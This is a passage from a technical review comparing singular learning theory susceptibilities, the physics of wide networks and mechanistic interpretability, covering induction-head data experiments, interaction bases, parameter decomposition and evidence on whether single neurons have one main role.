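| More "almost equal" | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" examples, all 100 networks learned to count. With more "almost equal" examples, more networks learned to check the nesting. This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about generalisation that training accuracy does not, since every network could fit the training data either way.

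The evidence for the proposed mechanism is mixed. The "almost equal" examples were supposed to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it. The balance shifted towards nesting only because λ for nesting fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. "Almost nested" sequences make up about 0.5% of random sequences, but they became more than a third of the incorrect training examples. The new data may also have changed how easily gradient descent finds each rule, which would shift the results even if λ had no causal role.

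The method also required networks of both kinds. Wang and Murfet identified them by their accuracy on the omitted sequences, then averaged the susceptibilities of the three most accurate networks and the three least accurate. Setting this target required knowing that two rules were possible.

### Whether simpler rules would work as well

A person who knew both rules might have guessed which parentheses examples to add, though this is easy to say in hindsight. In an "almost equal" sequence, the nesting is wrong over a long stretch while the counts differ by only two, so checking the nesting should be the easier way to reject it. In an "almost nested" sequence, the nesting fails only at the last two symbols. A fair comparison would be to select examples by a measure that takes less compute, such as the difference in loss between the two groups of networks, and then retrain.

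A simple rule that requires no sampling does work for induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-weight language model while ignoring the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended up 66% lower than with ordinary training. After 5,000 steps, this accuracy was 13.3%, compared with 93.5% for a model trained while ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

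A more selective method may still have an advantage when the aim is to speed up the formation of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used the classical influence function, with an approximate Hessian for one head's weights, to find the training samples that most strengthen that head. Duplicating these samples made induction heads form faster in Pythia-14M than duplicating control samples matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and type of text. Repetition alone therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect. This result supports influence functions, but nobody appears to have made the same comparison for susceptibilities.

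These interventions also help show what the induction circuit contributes to generalisation. Chen and colleagues found that a common measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss from early to late tokens in a text, rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Şahin and colleagues found that this kind of measure mostly reflects copying. They tested 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries with theirs. The model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the correct answer was not the label of any example in the prompt, the model with suppressed copying did better, averaging 22.1% against 15.1%. The induction circuit, which susceptibilities pick out most clearly, is therefore not necessary for this more abstract kind of generalisation.

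### Whether a linear response can predict a training run

The equation dμ = nβX dq applies to a small change in the data and a posterior around one trained network. A training run passes through many very different networks, and setting a data weight to 0, 2 or 4 is not a small change. In the induction experiment, the second component's share of the variance fell sharply at weight 0 but did not rise at weights 2 and 4. This share is not one of the averages in μ, but its one-sided change is hard to reconcile with a linear response. A direct test would compare the predicted dμ with the change in the averages after retraining, for several sizes of dq.

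The same change in the data can also help or harm depending on when it happens. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, multiplied the loss on repeated pairs by 4 for 500 steps at different points in training, in a transformer with 3 million weights. In the earliest periods, this delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming properly. Around step 2,000 it had little effect on when they formed, and from step 4,000 it made them form sooner. A single matrix X measured at the end of training cannot represent this dependence on timing. Wang and Murfet reweighted the data throughout training, so the later benefit presumably outweighed any early harm.

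Lee and colleagues also measured the covariance between the losses on different repeated tokens during ordinary training. Extra weight began to help at about the time this covariance started to grow quickly. Repeated local measurements might therefore help guide training even if a single measurement cannot. Wang and Murfet also hope to adjust the data as training proceeds, but their experiments fix the data weights in advance.

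Some interventions change only the speed of learning. Chen and colleagues removed or duplicated at most 10% of the samples from the period when the heads form. The heads appeared later with samples removed and sooner with samples duplicated, but eventually reached similar strength. Copying also helps on many other samples, which probably explains why the heads recovered here but not in Wang and Murfet's networks with weight 0.

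### Larger models

No published work appears to have repeated either of Wang and Murfet's main experiments on a larger model. Chen and colleagues retrained models with up to 160 million weights, but only identified influential samples for models with 1 and 7 billion weights. In the 160-million-weight model, some induction heads became much weaker after an intervention while others became stronger. If one head can take over another's function in this way, changing the average for one head may have little effect on the whole circuit.

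The amount of computation is another obstacle. Scoring enough tokens for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small transformer once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models get larger, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components grows only in proportion to the number of weights. They also suggest training a second network to predict the scores. The simple rule of Şahin and colleagues has already been tried at 2.8 billion weights, with results similar to those at 1 billion.

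## Comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Induction heads appear so often in these experiments because other researchers had already worked out what they do. That work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm a network runs. The AI company Anthropic (2023) described the method as breaking a network into components and learning what each does and how they interact, in order to reason about the whole. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, compare this goal to reading a computer program. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and their connections, and predicts what the network will do after someone changes a part.

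### Two descriptions of an induction head

In the induction circuit, a head in the first layer records the previous token at each position. An induction head in the second layer finds the position whose record matches the current token and copies that position's token to the output. If a text contains "the cat sat" and later "the" again, the record at "cat" matches, so the circuit predicts "cat".

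We can use these steps to predict the effects of untested changes. If the first-layer head stopped working, the induction head should find no match, even though its own weights would be intact. If the first-layer head attended two positions back instead of one, the record "the" would be stored at "sat", and the network should predict "sat".

A susceptibility is a single number for each head and token. *Structural Inference* used these numbers to group the right heads together, but nothing in them corresponds to the record or the match.

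Even the relation between two heads can stay ambiguous. In one network, the first head writes the record with strength p and the second uses it with strength q, so the output is pq. In another, each head supplies half of the answer, and the output is p + q. The correct value is 1, which the first network produces at p = q = 1 and the second at p = q = 1/2. With half the squared error as the loss, changing either p or q alone by δ gives K = δ²/2 in both networks. Averages of the loss with only one head varying are therefore the same for both.

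If both heads vary together, t⟨K⟩ tends to 1/2 in both networks, compared with 1 for two heads with unrelated jobs. We can therefore tell from this comparison that the heads are related, but not whether one feeds the other or they share the work. Removing a head distinguishes these two cases. With p = 0, the chain outputs 0 whatever q is, while the other network still outputs 1/2 and recovers fully if q rises to 1.

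### Removing redundant weights before reading the network

Circuit analysis has its own difficulty, which is that many different weights implement the same function. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use singular learning theory to look for this redundancy, so that researchers can remove it before they read the network. They identify three sources besides the known symmetries of the architecture:

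- The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent. If two neurons always have equal activations, only the sum of their weights to each neuron in the next layer matters. Every such dependence frees as many weights as the next layer has neurons.
- The gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent, so that some changes in the layer have no first-order effect on the output. The Hessian then has zero eigenvalues, but higher-order terms can still raise the loss.
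- Several ReLU neurons may be active on exactly the same examples. They then behave like a linear layer, and one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. A group of k such neurons has up to k² free directions, so ten neurons have 100 instead of the usual ten from rescaling.

They also adapt the learning coefficient, λ. A change to the weights can help on some examples and hurt on others without affecting the average loss, so they replace the loss with the mean squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original network's. To count near-redundancy, they measure λ at a chosen loss level ε instead of in the limit ε → 0, an idea they credit to Vaintrob. For example, for the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, λ is about 1/4 at losses well above 0.0001 and about 1/2 at losses well below it. They leave open how to choose ε, which is much the same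 problem as choosing nβ for a susceptibility, because a posterior at t = nβ typically reaches losses of about λ/t.

They propose the interaction basis, a new set of coordinates for each layer's activations. It uses two matrices averaged over the data. A contains the expected products of activations, and G contains the expected products of gradients from the neural feature ansatz. The first step rotates and rescales the activations until A is the identity, and drops directions in which they never vary. The next step rotates them again until G is diagonal, and drops directions that don't affect the output. If the layer's activations undergo an invertible linear change that the next weights undo, the resulting basis stays the same up to reflections, unless some eigenvalues coincide.

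A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), tested a version that uses gradients with respect to the next layer and scales each direction by its effect on that layer. For f(x) = abx, this turns the hidden activation ax into abx, up to sign, so the result no longer depends on the arbitrary split of the product ab between a and b.

The basis worked best on small image networks trained on CIFAR-10, where it needed fewer connections than principal component analysis to preserve accuracy, in every layer and for all five random starts. It also isolated a single direction that separates animals from vehicles. Setting the value along this direction to the average for the true category raised accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain is expected because the intervention supplies part of the answer, but the result shows that later layers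 use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

On networks trained to add modulo 113, the results were mixed. On GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model, the basis did not make the network easier to interpret. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most others had no clear meaning, which was also largely true of principal components. *The Local Interaction Basis* concludes that the method in its current form does not apply to large language models. One possible reason is that the basis never has more directions than the layer has dimensions. If a network stores more features than dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition, no such basis can separate them all.

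### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition allows more parts than dimensions, and it divides the weights instead of the activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each term, called a subcomponent, reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. The aim is a sum in which only a few terms matter for any given input.

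A second network learns to predict an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each term on each input. To test these values, the method multiplies each term by a factor between g_c and 1 and checks that the network's output stays almost the same. A term with g_c = 1 therefore stays unchanged, and lower values let the term shrink further, down to zero when g_c = 0. The test must include partial removals and combinations that shrink some terms more than others. Otherwise two terms that cancel each other would both seem unimportant, because removing both has no effect even if removing only one does.

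*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) draws the factors at random, so its loss, like a correlation function, is an average over a probability distribution on weights. This distribution differs from the Gibbs posterior and depends on the input. Methods of this kind recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including ones in superposition, and found the induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial induction task.

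Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also search for the factors that do the most damage. They applied this adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The model used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many respond to recognisable categories of input, and they report a first success in editing the model's predictions about emotions by hand.

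The decomposition is only approximately faithful. Keeping just the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Twenty steps of adversarial search moved the output distribution by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.83, and 160 steps moved it by 25. One therefore cannot remove every combination of unimportant parts without substantially changing the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

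Subcomponents in the attention layers typically span several heads, but most susceptibility studies vary one head at a time. If a mechanism spans three heads, its effect is divided among three rows of the susceptibility matrix, each of which also contains parts of other mechanisms.

### Why weight statistics depend on the basis

The choice of parts affects simple averages of weights even more. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. No nonlinearity singles out the stream's coordinates, so rotating them and adjusting all the weights to match changes no predictions. Suppose the weights from two of these coordinates have ⟨w₁²⟩ = 2, ⟨w₂²⟩ = 1 and ⟨w₁w₂⟩ = 0. After a 45-degree rotation, both mean squares are 1.5 and the average product has magnitude 0.5, so the correlation has magnitude 1/3. Neither the original correlation of 0 nor the new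 one is a fact about what the network learned, because the rotation only changes the coordinates used to describe it.

The nonlinearity in a transformer's fully connected (MLP) layers acts on each hidden neuron separately, so mixing two neurons generally changes the predictions, except where they are always active together. Rotating the residual stream does not change the dot product w_i · w_k of two neurons' incoming weights. Stretching the coordinates changes this dot product but not w_iᵀAw_k, which is the average product, over the data, of the weighted sums that the two neurons receive.

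### Evidence that single neurons have one main role

Comparing neurons in this way is informative only if each has an identifiable role. In a 2023 paper, Anthropic described neurons as a poor unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a response to this problem. Several 2026 studies supported a more favourable view of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

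*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most apparent mixtures of jobs to one job gradually expanding. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He describes the audits behind these estimates as preliminary, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

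*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but it adds the token "John" in both cases.

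Predictions test an interpretation better than labels do, because people can stretch labels to fit. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues wrote descriptions of neurons in a model with 35 billion weights. A judge model that saw only a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. Activations simulated from the descriptions also recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron, which is stronger evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested interventions, and steered models with single neurons' output vectors about as well as with trained methods.

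*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports measurements on 23 open models. To keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons on each token. The largest needs 21.5%, but that is about twenty times as many neurons. This is consistent with the finding that most neurons have one main role, but it means that a complete account of a single prediction gets longer as models grow.

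Superposition may also persist outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because parameter decomposition found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. That would fit the failure of the interaction basis on GPT2-small.

### What this implies for correlations between neurons

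If most neurons have one main role, correlations between particular neurons become more meaningful, while averages over a whole layer, such as WᵀW/N, become harder to justify.

One could instead look for pairs of neurons with unusually similar incoming weights. In the 67-million-weight model, each MLP neuron has 768 incoming weights and each layer has 3,072 neurons, which form about 4.7 million pairs. Random vectors would have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04 and a maximum of about 0.19 across that many pairs, so only values well above 0.2 would stand out. Trained weights may share directions that raise all the similarities, and one would have to subtract those directions first.

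Many current language models use gated neurons, which introduce an ambiguity of sign. Such a neuron has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and adds the vector

v × SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

to the residual stream, where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Reversing the signs of u and v changes nothing in the output, but it exchanges the neuron's positive and negative poles. A positive correlation between the u vectors of two neurons is therefore as arbitrary as the sign of a in f(x) = abx. Products such as u_j v_l are unaffected.

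The output weights may be easier to interpret than the input weights. The "John" neuron responds to two unrelated contexts, but its output has one meaning. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it reasonable to compare output vectors from different layers.

Turner and colleagues study interference weights, which can form large connections between interpretable parts through the residual stream but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. A correlation computed from weights alone includes these connections at full strength, so one would need to scale each connection by how often both ends are active together, or by its effect on the loss.

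### The three approaches compared

The table compares mechanistic interpretability with the two theories behind most of the calculations in the earlier sections.

| | Singular learning theory | Physics of wide networks | Mechanistic interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object measured | Averages and covariances of losses over nearby weights | Order parameters, such as kernels and overlaps | Weights, activations and the effects of removing parts |
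| Main assumptions | Accurate sampling; for the geometry, also an analytic loss and large n | Wide layers, and often random teachers | The chosen parts are meaningful units |
| Detail | One number per component and example | A few numbers per layer, or one per neuron with a known teacher | Features, connections and steps |
| Scale reached | 1.4 billion weights for susceptibilities, 6.9 billion for λ | Infinite width in theory, mostly hundreds or thousands of neurons in simulations | 67 million weights for parameter decomposition, trillions for inspecting neurons |
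| Causal tests | Retraining small networks on changed data | Changing the width, the amount of data or its statistics | Removing, steering and editing parts |

Singular learning theory is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Computing a susceptibility requires no list of features and no guess about the algorithm, so Wang and colleagues could find the group of space tokens in their map without looking for it. The theory also links structure to training data, as the patterning experiments with parentheses showed. Its weakness is that getting from a pattern in the covariances to a mechanism has so far depended on someone already knowing the mechanism.

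The physics of wide networks can predict a network's error, and how much data a feature needs, before the network is trained, which neither of the other approaches does. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for a theory of this kind, which would describe coarse statistics of training and leave out much of the detail. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to support the other. The physics of wide networks is limited in that its most detailed results, on individual neurons, come from random teachers.

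Of the two approaches, only mechanistic interpretability describes the steps of a network's computation, so only it offers predictions for changes too large for a linear response. Researchers have also applied it to the largest models. But its accounts mostly cover particular behaviours or parts of a model, and a full description of a large model remains far off. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that goal. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's work has shifted over the past year towards research likely to affect AI safety within 18 months.

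Some combinations of the two approaches look practical now. For example, one could test whether strong features appear before weak ones in a real network, as the physics of wide networks predicts. Descriptions of neurons would supply the list of features, and the rise in loss after removing a neuron would measure the strength of its feature. Saved checkpoints would then show when each neuron took on its role.

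Parameter decomposition could also supply better components for susceptibilities. The sampler would vary one number that multiplies a single subcomponent, instead of all the weights of a head. With about 10,000 subcomponents and 64,000 steps each, this would take 24 times as many steps as Gordon and colleagues needed for Pythia-1.4B. But the model would be about one-twentieth the size, so the total computation might be similar.

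Such a measurement would test both methods. If a group of subcomponents has zero importance on a group of examples, shrinking any one of them should leave the losses on those examples unchanged, so the rank bound of Snikkers and colleagues should hold approximately for that block of the susceptibility matrix. A clearly higher rank would mean that the decomposition had missed a dependence or that the sampler was inaccurate, and removing the subcomponents directly would show which explanation was right.
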